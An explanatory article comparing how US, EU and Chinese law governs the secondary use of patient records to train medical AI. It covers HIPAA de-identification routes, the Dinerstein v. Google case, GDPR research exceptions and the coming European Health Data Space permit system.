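# Patient-Data Rules in China, the EU and the US and the Race to Train Medical AI

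## The argument, and how patient records become training data

Medical AI is software that learns from patient data to do part of a clinician's work, such as finding a tumour on a scan or predicting how a patient will respond to a drug. Hospitals collect most of these data to treat patients. Training a model on them is a *secondary use*, meaning a use other than treating those patients. The main laws on secondary use are the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in the United States, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) in China.

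Since the late 2010s, several commentators have argued that China has looser patient-data rules than the EU or the US, so its developers get more training data. They say this data gives the developers a lead in medical AI, but that Chinese patients are somewhat worse off as a result.

### How the argument took shape

In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported on Infervision, a four-year-old Beijing company whose software helps radiologists find lung nodules, small growths that are sometimes early cancers. Infervision had gathered more than a million scans from Chinese hospitals to train and test its software, according to *Dr. Eric Topol*, a summary in Becker's Hospital Review. American companies had to negotiate with many data holders under strict privacy rules, and IBM had spent more than $3.5 billion since 2015 buying software companies to amass patient records. Infervision's chief scientist,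 Yufeng Deng, said that big American academic hospitals put applicants through a long series of procedures, while in China the process was "less well-defined". Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research in California, saw a "decided advantage" for China because of the quantity of data and government support.

*Wired*'s report also contained evidence against the argument. China already required researchers to use anonymised records and was adding protections. Topol was unsure how well a model trained on data from Chinese patients and machines would work on American ones, and Infervision had refined its software with American data before using it on American patients.

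Topol made a similar point in February 2019, when the *New York Times* covered a system that diagnosed childhood illnesses from written records. The story, which Pulse Uganda reprinted as *AI Shows Promise as a Physician Assistant*, described training data from 1.3 million visits by nearly 600,000 patients, all at one hospital in Guangzhou. Topol said China "does not have nearly the same obstacles". But the story also gave other reasons for the size of the collection. The average American hospital is smaller, and Kang Zhang, one of the researchers, stressed the size of China's population. A giant hospital in a country of 1.4 billion people would hold more records than an average American one even if the two countries had the same privacy laws.

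People have used the same premise to argue for opposite policies. Later in 2019 Topol and the investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that Chinese companies and academics had "unfettered access to personal health data", according to Scripps's *US and China should collaborate, not compete, to bring AI to healthcare* (2019). They wanted more cooperation and objected to a US order forcing the Chinese company iCarbonX to give up its majority stake in the American firm PatientsLikeMe. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, treated Chinese data collection as a threat. Its *U.S.-China Links in Healthcare and Biotechnology* (2020) described health data as a national priority that Beijing pursued by legal and illicit means. The report also says that Infervision had 190,000 lung scans from 52 hospitals by April 2020, after adapting its software to detect COVID-19.

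The fullest statement of the argument came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. In *China and Medical AI*, Schuerger, Venkatram and Quinn (2024) called biological data "a limiting factor" for medical AI and concluded that China's strategy "may give China an edge". Part of the advantage they describe is administrative. Chinese policy requires hospitals to digitise their records, sets common formats and builds national data centres, while an American company must negotiate with each hospital and then reconcile files that do not match. They add that foreigners cannot access Chinese data in return. Their argument therefore depends at least as much on state organisation as on lax privacy, and their appendix lists the PIPL, passed in 2021, as requiring consent for the use of medical information. They also warn against taking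 Chinese companies' success stories at face value.

Some publications still make the argument more bluntly. Table.Media's *Why China has an advantage in medical AI* (2024) credits "less stringent privacy regulations" and connected public hospitals for getting Chinese products to market before American and European ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*, which is about AI in general, refers to China's "permissive legal environment".

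Doubts about the argument are about as old as the argument itself. Lee had written that if data are the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". CSET's *Messier than Oil*, an article on military AI, quoted the line and asked whether raw data give a meaningful advantage. Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, objected in a CSET news item, *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*, that data are not "a general-purpose resource". Lung scans, for instance, do little for a model that reads heart tracings. MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) compared the quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access of each country's data. It put the US ahead on quality and diversity, and said American hospitals had an "enormous head start" in digitised, consistently structured records. The comparison was admittedly subjective and covered a single point in time, when Beijing was already paying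 for hospitals to catch up.

### The five claims inside it

Taken apart, the argument makes five claims:

1. China's rules on secondary use are looser than American and European rules.
2. Because of that difference, Chinese developers get more usable data.
3. More data make better models.
4. Better models become a lead in products or in patient care.
5. Patients pay a cost for the looser rules.

The first four claims are successive steps in the argument that loose rules produce a lead, and the argument needs all of them. The claim about harms is separate, since patients could lose privacy without anyone gaining a lead.

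The argument's assumption about how the rules differ is now in serious doubt. Its best-known statements date from 2019, two years before China's PIPL. The Atlantic Council's *Balancing openness and control*, published in June 2026, describes China's personal-data regime as one of the world's more restrictive, but that judgement relies heavily on controls on data exports, and the report also describes a system that enables large-scale use at home. According to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026), a Chinese national ethics body issued guidelines in August 2026 that require informed consent for AI imaging research and let participants withdraw it at any time. In *The US AI health data collision*, Sherman (2026) pointed out that American federal law limits only a few kinds of organisation, such as hospitals and insurers, and that many other companies have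 "far more freedom" to train AI on the same data.

The second claim is easy to confuse with the simpler claim that China has a lot of data. Testing the second claim would require comparing how much data the same hospital would release under each set of laws. The million scans at Infervision can't be used for that comparison, because population, hospital size and government support all raise the number.

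In *The Data Dilemma*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, Hyland (2026) accepts that Chinese law is more lenient and that scale matters, but still finds American firms competitive because they have more computing power, better access to funding and a favourable market structure. Some versions of the argument also assume that Chinese people care little about privacy. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI, disputed this in an interview with Vanian (2019). Ding said that Chinese consumers are wary of companies that handle their data carelessly, and thought that sustainable AI development would require better data protection.

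### Images, records and genomes

Medical AI draws mainly on three types of data. The first is images, including X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and photographs of the retina. Developers use them to train software that detects disease or tracks it over time. The Chinese company Airdoc, for example, trained its eye-disease software on more than 200,000 retinal photographs from 16 clinical settings, as Schuerger and colleagues report.

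Electronic records hold diagnoses, medication, test results and doctors' notes. Developers can use them to train models that predict what will happen to a patient or suggest a diagnosis, as in Guangzhou, and health authorities can use them to track the spread of an infection.

A genome is a person's full DNA sequence, about three billion base pairs containing some 20,000 genes. Researchers search genomes for mutations that cause disease or change how a drug works. They usually need the medical record too, because a sequence alone does not show whether the person fell ill. Chinese law puts genomes in a separate category, human genetic resources, which has its own controls.

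### From hospital archive to trained model

Patient records come from routine care, which is not designed to produce training data. A doctor orders a scan because a patient has a cough, a technician uses whichever scanner the hospital owns, and a radiologist dictates a report. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* (Anghel, Anghel and colleagues, 2026) describes the gaps that result. A blood value may be missing because the patient was not ill enough to need the test, there was not enough money for it, or another clinic did it. A model that treats these blanks as equivalent can learn something false.

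The next step is to extract the images. Developers often have no direct access to a hospital's image archive, so authorised staff must find and copy the files, and an ethics committee generally has to approve the project first. Researchers typically don't obtain written consent for studies of existing scans, which require nothing further from the patient, according to *On the Analyses of Medical Images Using Traditional Machine Learning Techniques*. The team also has to decide what counts as one case. If it treats five admissions of one patient as five independent cases, the collection looks bigger than it is, and the same person can end up in both the training and test data.

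Then someone must remove the identifiers, which is harder for a scan than for a spreadsheet. Hospitals store scans in the DICOM format, which combines an image with a header of text fields. The National Cancer Institute warns that both parts can contain identifying information. A name may be burned into the image, and the *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) lists more unusual cases, such as a visible serial number on a pacemaker or a name on a piece of jewellery. Jiang, Xie and Wan (2025), in *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge*, masked pixels, shifted dates, and replaced or deleted text. If the software moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, the interval between two scans stays the same, which matters when growth is a warning sign. Free-text reports can also contain names, and scans of the head show the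 face. The American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin cites a review of six programs that remove faces from brain MRIs, the best of which succeeded 89% of the time.

A label is the answer the model should learn to give. For a lung nodule, it might be a radiologist's outline plus a record of whether the nodule was cancer. Pathology or the patient's later history shows this most reliably, and an expert's reading of the image is a less accurate substitute, as *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning* explains. Billing codes are even less reliable. Labelling takes expert time, and *Preparing Medical Imaging Data for Machine Learning* (2020) names the supply of large, representative, expertly labelled collections among the field's chief obstacles. A count of raw scans, such as Infervision's million, therefore gives only a rough idea of how much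 data a developer can use.

In standard training, a program runs a scan through the model, compares the output with the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. The chest CT model in *JECT* (2026) went through 173,185 scans 50 times and then trained for 10 more rounds at higher resolution. Many newer models also learn from radiologists' reports, which saves some labelling by hand and makes a scan with its report much more useful than a scan alone.

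The last step is *external validation*, a test on patients from hospitals or countries that supplied none of the training data. *GreenRFM* (2026) tested a model trained on public collections, including abdominal scans from Stanford, on 29,377 chest scans from a hospital in Anhui province, China. Such tests matter because *distribution shift*, a difference between the patients a model was trained on and those it is used on, can lower the model's accuracy.

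Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation*, give a sense of the possible size of the effect. Their team, at Alibaba's research academy and several Chinese universities and hospitals, measured how well models outline organs and lesions with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the region the model marks and B is the region in the reference annotation, so a score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. Specialist networks, each trained on a single collection, averaged 0.799 on unseen scans from their own collections and 0.319 on scans from outside them. Alibaba's general model, trained on many collections together, scored 0.816 on the inside tests and 0.658 on the outside ones. The inside and outside tests covered different sets of organs and lesions, so distribution shift may not explain the whole drop.

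### De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymised data

Newspapers tend to use these words interchangeably, but in law, which one applies can determine whether a developer needs permission. For example, a hospital might file a 63-year-old woman's chest scan under her name and hospital number.

The hospital *pseudonymises* the scan by replacing the patient's name and number with a code, such as A-1047, and keeping a list that matches codes to patients. Anyone with the list can still link the scan back to the patient. This is a privacy risk, but the hospital keeps the list so that it can attach next year's biopsy result to the right scan.

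In American law, a patient record is *de-identified* once the hospital has removed identifiers to the standard that HIPAA sets. HIPAA then no longer applies to the record, though a person with enough outside information might still be able to work out whose it is.

*Anonymised* data can no longer be tied to a person, and EU and Chinese privacy law stop applying only once data reach this standard. A table counting nodules by age group meets it easily but cannot train a nodule detector. The detailed data that can train one are harder to anonymise, and a whole genome is harder still because it is nearly unique to one person. The legal tests differ between the three systems, so the same file of coded scans may fall outside HIPAA in the US but still be personal data in the EU or China.

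### A request for 500,000 chest scans

Suppose a company asks three hospitals in its own country for 500,000 chest CT scans, with their reports, to train a lung-nodule detector that it will sell. The patients had their scans during ordinary care, and nobody asked them at the time about AI.

The request is large by the standards of published research. CT-RATE, a widely used open collection, has 25,692 chest scans with reports from 21,304 patients, according to *RadAgent* (2026). Duke University's RAD-ChestCT has 36,316 scans, and the university has released a tenth of them. Xie and colleagues assembled 195,921 CT scans of all parts of the body, 184,466 of them from 73 public datasets, so a developer can collect many scans without asking a hospital. Their scans average just over 300 slices each, and at that rate the company's order would contain more than 150 million images.

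Most of the scans behind *JECT* came from one large referral hospital, which contributed the first chest CT of every patient from 2003 to 2020. With CT-RATE's training scans added, the total was 173,185. Three hospitals of that size could just about supply the scans needed, but they would have to open nearly two decades of archives and probably include repeat scans. Asking each patient for consent would mean tracing hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom have since moved or died.

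The company also wants to know which nodules turned out to be cancer. To provide this, the hospitals must match each scan to later biopsies and follow-up visits, so they need a code for every patient at least until the matching is done. Before sending anything, they must find out whether they need agreement from the patients, an ethics committee or a public authority, what they must remove from the files, whether the files may leave the hospital at all, and whether the rules differ for a commercial buyer.

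## United States: de-identified records can be used and sold without consent

In the US, a company that wants 500,000 chest scans can get them without patients' consent if the hospitals first remove the information that identifies the patients. HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which regulates the use and release of patient records, sets strict conditions for identifiable records but none for records that a hospital has properly de-identified.

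### Whom HIPAA binds

The rule binds health insurers, the clearinghouses that process medical claims, and doctors, hospitals and other providers that bill electronically. It also binds contractors who handle patient records for them, known as business associates. HHS, the federal health department, enforces the rule. The department's guidance defines a protected record as health information, whether on paper, on a computer or in speech, that identifies a patient or that someone could reasonably use to identify one.

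HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the record. If the 63-year-old woman from the earlier example downloads her chest scan and uploads it to a chatbot to ask about a nodule, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but not the chatbot company's, unless the company is working for the hospital. Nor does HIPAA cover the data held by most fitness trackers, period trackers and symptom checkers. It therefore doesn't prevent an AI company from collecting identifiable records directly from patients and training on them.

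What the company can do with those records depends mainly on its own terms, state law and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2023 the FTC took action against GoodRx, a drug-discount app that had shared users' health data with Facebook and Google after promising not to, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. A company faces much less legal risk if it tells users plainly that it trains on their uploads.

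### Four routes from the archive to the developer

A hospital has four main ways to release records for training a model. The most obvious is *authorisation*, in which the patient signs a form that says who will receive the records and why. *Research*, an HHS guidance page, allows a research authorisation to run indefinitely and lets a hospital combine it with consent to join a study. Authorisation suits clinical trials, where researchers meet every participant anyway, but not an archive of old scans.

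An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, can also *waive* authorisation for research. It must find three things:

- The project poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy. The researchers need a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and must promise in writing not to reuse the records or pass them on, with a few exceptions such as other permitted research.
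- They could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
- They could not practicably do it without identifiable records.

The third condition is a problem for many AI developers, because training a model rarely requires anyone's name. The definition of research may also be a problem, because HHS defines it as work designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a project meant only to improve a private product may not fit.

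The third route is a *limited data set*. The hospital removes 16 types of direct identifier, such as names, street addresses and record numbers, but can keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. Under the rule, published in the eCFR as *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the recipient must sign a data use agreement and can use the file only for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient must also agree to safeguard the data, report any misuse and make no attempt to identify or contact the patients. The dates help developers because they show, for example, that a biopsy came four months after a scan.

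The fourth route is *de-identification*, and the rule offers two methods. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, device serial numbers, full-face images, every part of a date except the year, and exact ages over 89. The hospital can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

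Under the second method, a statistical expert determines that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", and documents the reasoning. HHS sets no numerical limit on the risk and doesn't require the expert to have a particular degree. The expert can delete risky values, make them less precise (an age of 36 becomes 35–44) or change them slightly (36 becomes 34). One common measure is k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least *k* people on the features an outsider could look up, such as age, sex and ZIP code. If *k* is 2, someone who knows all three can't tell which of at least two people a record describes.

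According to HHS's guidance, the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for an estimated 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code are unique for more than half. If the company's 500,000 scans came from 500,000 people who resembled the general population, the first combination would single out about 200 of them and the second more than 250,000. To identify them, an outsider would still need a list with names on it, such as a voter roll. When HHS wrote the guidance, North Carolina's voter roll was free and Wisconsin's cost more than $15,000. Since the expert has to consider who will receive the file, a version that is acceptable for a small start-up might not be for a company that holds millions of people's location histories.

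The hospital can also keep a code for each patient, such as A-1047, as long as it does not derive the code from the patient's details or reveal how to reverse it. A coded file can therefore count as de-identified in the US but only as pseudonymised in Europe.

The routes also differ in what a hospital can charge. HIPAA bars it from selling identifiable records without the patients' authorisation, and Dickinson Wright, a law firm, notes that "sale" includes leases, licences and access agreements. Research is exempt only if the hospital charges no more than a reasonable fee for preparing and sending the data. The ban also covers limited data sets, because they count as identifiable.

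| Route | Does the patient agree? | Main test | What the recipient can do | What the hospital can charge for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Yes | A signed form states the recipient and purpose | What the form describes | Any price, if the patient has authorised a sale |
| Waiver | No | An ethics board makes three findings | The approved research, with little onward sharing | Its costs |
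| Limited data set | No | The hospital removes 16 identifiers and the recipient signs a contract | What the contract allows | Its costs |
| De-identification | No | The hospital removes 18 identifiers, or an expert finds the risk "very small" | Anything, as far as HIPAA is concerned, including resale | Any price |

### How the market works

The rule's definitions in the eCFR count creating de-identified data as part of a hospital's own operations, so the hospital needs no permission to do it. The hospital can also use a contractor, but under HHS's guidance the contractor can de-identify records only if its contract with the hospital authorises this. That authorisation is commercially important because a billing company or record-system vendor that gets it into hundreds of hospital contracts can build a large collection from data it received for another purpose.

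Contractors can also combine identifiable records from several hospitals, but the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) limits this to analyses that relate to those hospitals' own operations. Once the records are de-identified, that limit no longer applies. Brokers then have to match a patient's hospital scan with the same patient's pharmacy prescriptions, when neither file has a name. Companies such as Datavant sell software that turns identifying details into a scrambled token, so that the same person gets the same token in both files. A token derived from a patient's details would not be allowed under the Safe Harbor list, but an expert can approve it under the other method.

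Several types of seller have emerged under these rules. A group of hospital systems set up Truveta to license their de-identified records. Epic, a large vendor of record systems, pools its customers' records, without direct identifiers, in a research database called Cosmos. According to Mondaq, HIPAA doesn't require buyers of de-identified data to sign a data use agreement, though a careful seller will usually ask for a contract that forbids re-identification.

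### Two Google projects

Google's work with the University of Chicago shows how hard it is for a patient to challenge such a deal. In December 2016 the university agreed to give Google the records of every adult it had treated from January 2010 to June 2016, so that they could train models to predict events such as readmission to hospital. According to the 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Dinerstein v. Google*, the files included diagnoses, medications, test results, dates of service and doctors' free-text notes. The University of California, San Francisco, supplied records for the same study without the dates or notes.

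Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the Chicago hospital twice in June 2015, sued on behalf of the patients. He argued that Google could identify patients by matching the dates in their records with location data from their phones. He did not allege that Google had done this.

Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed the case in September 2020 because Dinerstein could not show a financial loss that the law recognises. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so he had to rely on state-law claims such as breach of contract. The files contained dates, so they could not pass the 18-identifier test, but they appeared to meet the conditions for a limited data set, which is what the contract called them. Ethics boards had also approved the study. However, the university had received a perpetual licence to use Google's trained models for its own non-commercial research. Pallmeyer agreed with Dinerstein that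 this licence plausibly counted as payment, which would make the transfer a sale of identifiable records without authorisation.

In July 2023 a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, upheld the dismissal on a different ground. It held that Dinerstein had no standing to sue because he had suffered no concrete injury and the risk of re-identification was speculative, according to the summary in Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* (2023). Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) called the decision "a major win for privacy compliance officers". But because the court ruled on standing, it did not decide whether a hospital can accept a licence to a model in return for a limited data set.

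Project Nightingale involved much more revealing files. In November 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain, was giving Google the records of millions of patients in 21 states, including names and dates of birth. Ascension had told neither the patients nor their doctors. HHS opened an inquiry. Both companies said the arrangement complied with HIPAA. They argued that Google was working as Ascension's contractor, and that a hospital needs no authorisation to share identifiable records with a contractor that helps run its services.

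However, the contractor can use identifiable records only for the work in its contract. Google said its agreement barred it from using Ascension's data for anything else. A contractor that wants to train a general product for its own benefit would normally need the hospital's permission to de-identify the records first.

### State laws and recent federal changes

HIPAA sets a minimum, and states can add stronger protections. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 targets apps and websites that HIPAA does not cover. A company needs a consumer's consent to collect more health data than it needs to provide a requested service, and a separate signed authorisation to sell health data. Consumers can sue over violations. But the act exempts records that HIPAA already protects and patient records de-identified to HIPAA's standard, so it hardly affects a hospital's sale of scans.

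Since 2021, California has gone a little further by requiring contracts for the sale or licence of de-identified records to forbid re-identification and to allow further disclosure only to recipients who accept the same terms. It still does not require the patient's consent. In Illinois, Dinerstein also relied on a state law that gives patients the right to refuse to join a research programme. Pallmeyer held that this right covers research that directly diagnoses or treats patients, but not studies of their old records.

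Federal policy has recently focused on getting records to patients and their apps. HHS issued its final changes to the Privacy Rule in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing them (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). They include a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to personal health apps, online fee schedules and more sharing with social services (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). These changes leave the tests for de-identification as they were, but the free transfers could move many more identifiable records to companies outside HIPAA, at the patients' own request. Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari welcomed the changes but wanted simpler identity checks and records that AI can use (Health Data Management, 2026, *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps*).

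The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which a Senate committee approved in revised form in August 2026, would tell HHS to write rules on how HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard applies to data for training AI models. That standard requires hospitals to release no more identifiable information than a task needs. Because it currently covers only identifiable records, the rules might have little effect on the trade in de-identified ones. The committee also deleted a requirement that health apps tell users that HIPAA does not protect their data, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a blog post by the health-data company Sahha.

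### The 500,000 scans under US rules

Getting patients' authorisation is impractical for the company's order, since the hospitals would have to trace every patient. A waiver is unlikely, because the company would have to justify to the ethics board why its software needs names to find nodules. Researchers can get dead patients' records more easily, by stating that the work is solely research on the dead and that they need the records for it, but those records are only part of the archive.

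A limited data set would work and preserve the exact dates of scans and biopsies, but the company would have to show that its project was research, and it could pay the hospitals only their costs. If it also offered them free use of the finished detector, that could count as payment, which was the problem Pallmeyer saw in Chicago.

De-identification avoids most of these difficulties. The hospitals, or a contractor, would match each scan to later biopsies, replace the names with random codes and remove the other identifiers from the headers, images and reports. Safe Harbor does not allow exact dates, so the hospitals would probably hire an expert to approve a version of the data that keeps the number of days between scans.

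The company could then pay whatever price it had agreed, take the files away, train its commercial detector on them and resell them. HIPAA requires no ethics review or public permit for this, although many hospitals have their own review process. A buyer in China would face separate federal limits, which apply even to bulk de-identified health data.

### How strict is the US?

US law is strict about identifiable patient records, as is commonly believed. *Privacy Protection in Using Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats American and European law as more mature models from which China should learn. But developers mostly want scans and records without names, and HIPAA does not restrict the use of de-identified data at all. China would therefore struggle to gain an advantage by being more permissive about the *use* of such data.

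American developers do have trouble getting data. Schuerger and colleagues pointed to the need to partner with individual hospitals and the lack of common formats. HIPAA is not the main cause of either problem. It allows hospitals to release de-identified records but does not require them to, so a hospital can refuse, ask for a high price or sell to only one buyer. In 2018 the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported that Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had given the start-up Paige.AI exclusive rights to use its archive of 25 million tissue slides, so a rival company could not have got them even if it met a privacy standard.

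Liability is a partly legal obstacle to sharing records. Wang and colleagues cite an average cost of $10.1 million for a US organisation that suffered a medical data leak in the year to March 2022, and HHS settlements of more than $5 million with individual organisations. These figures concern leaks of identifiable records, but a hospital that overlooks names in a few thousand radiology reports before sharing them has also released identifiable records. The hospital bears much of that risk while the developer gets most of the benefit from the model, so a cautious hospital may well refuse a project that HIPAA allows.

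Some evidence suggests that privacy law is not the health sector's biggest complaint. After HHS asked for comments on AI, its leaders said in June 2026 that the sector wanted a coordinated strategy across agencies, support with implementation and governance, and help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). This is weak evidence about training data, since hospitals that buy AI have different concerns from companies that build it.

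HIPAA itself hinders developers mostly when they need more detailed data. Removing identifiers from doctors' notes is expensive, keeping exact dates requires an expert determination or a data use agreement, and linking a patient's records across several sources makes the patient easier to identify. It is less clear whether a genome counts as an identifier. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers includes fingerprints and voice prints but not DNA, though its last item covers any other unique identifying characteristic, which could well include a whole genome.

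## European Union: health data need a legal ground now and a permit system is coming

Coded scans that fall outside HIPAA in the US usually remain personal data in the EU, at least for the hospital, which needs a legal ground under the GDPR for every use of them. From March 2029, the European Health Data Space regulation will let developers apply for a public permit to train on patient records without asking the patients, and will require hospitals to supply the records.

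### Two legal tests

The GDPR has applied in every EU country since 2018. Its Article 6 requires anyone who uses personal data to have one of six legal bases, three of which could cover training a model. The patient can consent. A public hospital or university can rely on a public-interest task that the law assigns to it. A company can rely on its *legitimate interests* if it needs the data and those interests outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

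The use of health data must also fall under one of ten exceptions in Article 9, which otherwise prohibits it. Legitimate interest is not one of them, so a company with a good commercial reason to train a nodule detector could still break the law if no exception covers the training. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

One exception covers medical care, so a hospital can show a scan to its radiologist without special permission. The exceptions relevant to training AI are explicit consent, public health and scientific research.

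Consent must be informed, freely given and tied to a purpose, and patients can withdraw it at any time. The GDPR's preamble allows patients to agree to an area of research, such as lung cancer, when researchers can't yet name every project. Asking for consent works for new patients but is impractical for an old archive. The GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, though national law and medical confidentiality may.

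The public health exception covers work such as tracking an epidemic or monitoring the safety of medical devices. It applies only where an EU or national law allows the use and protects patients, so a company cannot rely on it just because its detector might save lives.

Scientific research is the most promising exception for developers. Under the GDPR, research includes privately funded work and counts as compatible with the purpose for which the hospital first collected the data. But the exception also requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

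The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on research in April 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026), they cover commercial research and research with AI, but not national research laws or the specific rules for health data. Those laws and rules often determine whether a developer can train AI on patient data.

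### Different answers in different countries

The GDPR also lets countries add their own conditions for health and genetic data. This has led to "diverging approaches" to research across the EU, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board Releases New Guidelines* (2026).

Ireland's 2018 health research regulations normally require explicit consent. Researchers who can't obtain it can ask a national committee to declare that the public interest in their study significantly outweighs the public interest in requiring consent. A 2021 amendment relaxed the rule for some low-risk reviews of existing records.

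Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals use their own patients' records for research without consent, but generally forbids them from passing the records to third parties unless the patient agrees or another law allows it. A German hospital can therefore train a model on its records more easily than it can send them to a company.

France's privacy regulator, CNIL, has published a standard procedure for studies of existing records. A company whose research is in the public interest can follow it without each patient's consent or a separate authorisation from CNIL, but patients must be told about the study and have a chance to object. Projects that do not fit the procedure need CNIL's authorisation.

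European law therefore does not require consent for medical AI as a general rule, although Ireland comes close to requiring it. A developer that wants scans from all three countries has to meet three sets of conditions.

### EDPS v SRB: when a code is enough

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so a developer may be able to avoid it by receiving scans without names. In a September 2025 ruling involving a failed bank, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, clarified when this works.

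The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the list that linked codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled that decision in 2023.

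The Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment. It held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of working out whom they describe. The data were still personal for the SRB because it held the list. The court also held that the SRB's duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depended on the SRB's position when it collected the data, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

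Suppose a hospital sends a company the 63-year-old woman's chest scan labeled A-1047 and keeps the list linking codes to names. If the company has no reasonable way to identify her, the GDPR may not apply to its copy. But the hospital is still disclosing personal data, so it needs an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception, and in principle it must tell patients who receives their data. The ruling helps the developer more than the hospital, which must agree to the deal.

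The company's position is also uncertain. A scan that comes with a detailed report, exact dates and a rare diagnosis is easier to trace to a patient than a scan alone, and a large technology company may hold other data that would help identify the patient. The EDPB was still working on anonymisation guidelines in April 2026, when it set up a team to finish them sooner, according to the Maltese regulator IDPC's *EDPB brings clarity to data processing for scientific research* (2026).

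### Findata, the Finnish precedent

Finland already has a permit system. A 2019 law created Findata, a public authority that began taking applications in 2020. It handles requests for records held by several organisations or by private clinics. Findata collects the records, links those that belong to the same person and replaces identity numbers with codes. Approved researchers then analyse the data in a *secure processing environment*, a controlled computer system from which they can take only anonymous results.

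The law gives Findata three months to decide on an application, or six in complicated cases, and more time to deliver the data. In its first years Findata had a backlog, and many researchers waited longer than the law allows. Under its early price list, it charged applicants from the European Economic Area €1,000 for a permit decision and others €3,000, plus €115 for each hour spent preparing the data, so 200 hours of preparation would cost €23,000. Use of the secure environment costs extra.

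These fees are small for a company, so the delays probably matter more. The law also restricts access by purpose. Findata can issue permits for individual patients' records for scientific research. For "development and innovation", which is how many companies would describe their work, the 2019 law allows only aggregated statistics, which can't train a nodule detector. A company therefore has to show that its project is research.

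### What the European Health Data Space will require

The European Health Data Space regulation (2025/327), in force since March 2025, will extend a similar system to all EU countries. It lists 17 categories of data that holders must make available for secondary use. They include electronic health records, insurance claims, data from medical devices and wellness apps, disease registries, genomes, clinical trials and biobanks.

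The duty to supply data applies to public and private hospitals and to organisations that do health research or develop health products, so an AI company may have to make its own collection available to a rival. Individuals and the smallest businesses are exempt unless a country decides otherwise. A holder can cite trade secrets or intellectual property, but these don't automatically exempt the data. The authority must first try to protect them, for example through a contract, and must refuse access if a serious risk remains.

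This goes much further than American law. HIPAA allowed Memorial Sloan Kettering to reserve its tissue slides for one start-up. A European hospital that withholds data to obstruct their use, or misses the deadline for supplying them, could face a fine for each day of delay.

Each country must set up at least one *health data access body*, a public authority that decides on applications to use health data. It can grant access to public or private applicants for certain purposes, among them scientific research that improves the quality or safety of care. Under the regulation, this research includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", and the preamble also counts privately funded research. A company can therefore use the data to train a product it intends to sell. It may not use the data for marketing, to set insurance premiums, to make decisions that harm the people the data describe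 or to develop harmful products such as tobacco.

### From application to trained model

An applicant must explain what it will do with the data, what benefit it expects, how long it needs access and what computing resources the work requires. It must also show why anonymised data would not be enough. If the access body agrees, the applicant receives pseudonymised data, and only the access body or a trusted third party keeps the information that links codes to patients.

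The GDPR still applies to data used under a permit. The European Health Data Space regulation provides the legal basis that Article 9 of the GDPR requires, but the applicant must also identify a basis under Article 6, which for a company would normally be legitimate interest. One application can cover several countries, but each country's access body makes its own decision.

The time limits allow for a fairly long wait:

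| Step | Standard limit | With an extension |
|---|---|---|
| The access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| The hospitals supply the data | 3 months | 6 months |
| The access body prepares the data and gives access | 2 months | Longer, if the access body sets a later date |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

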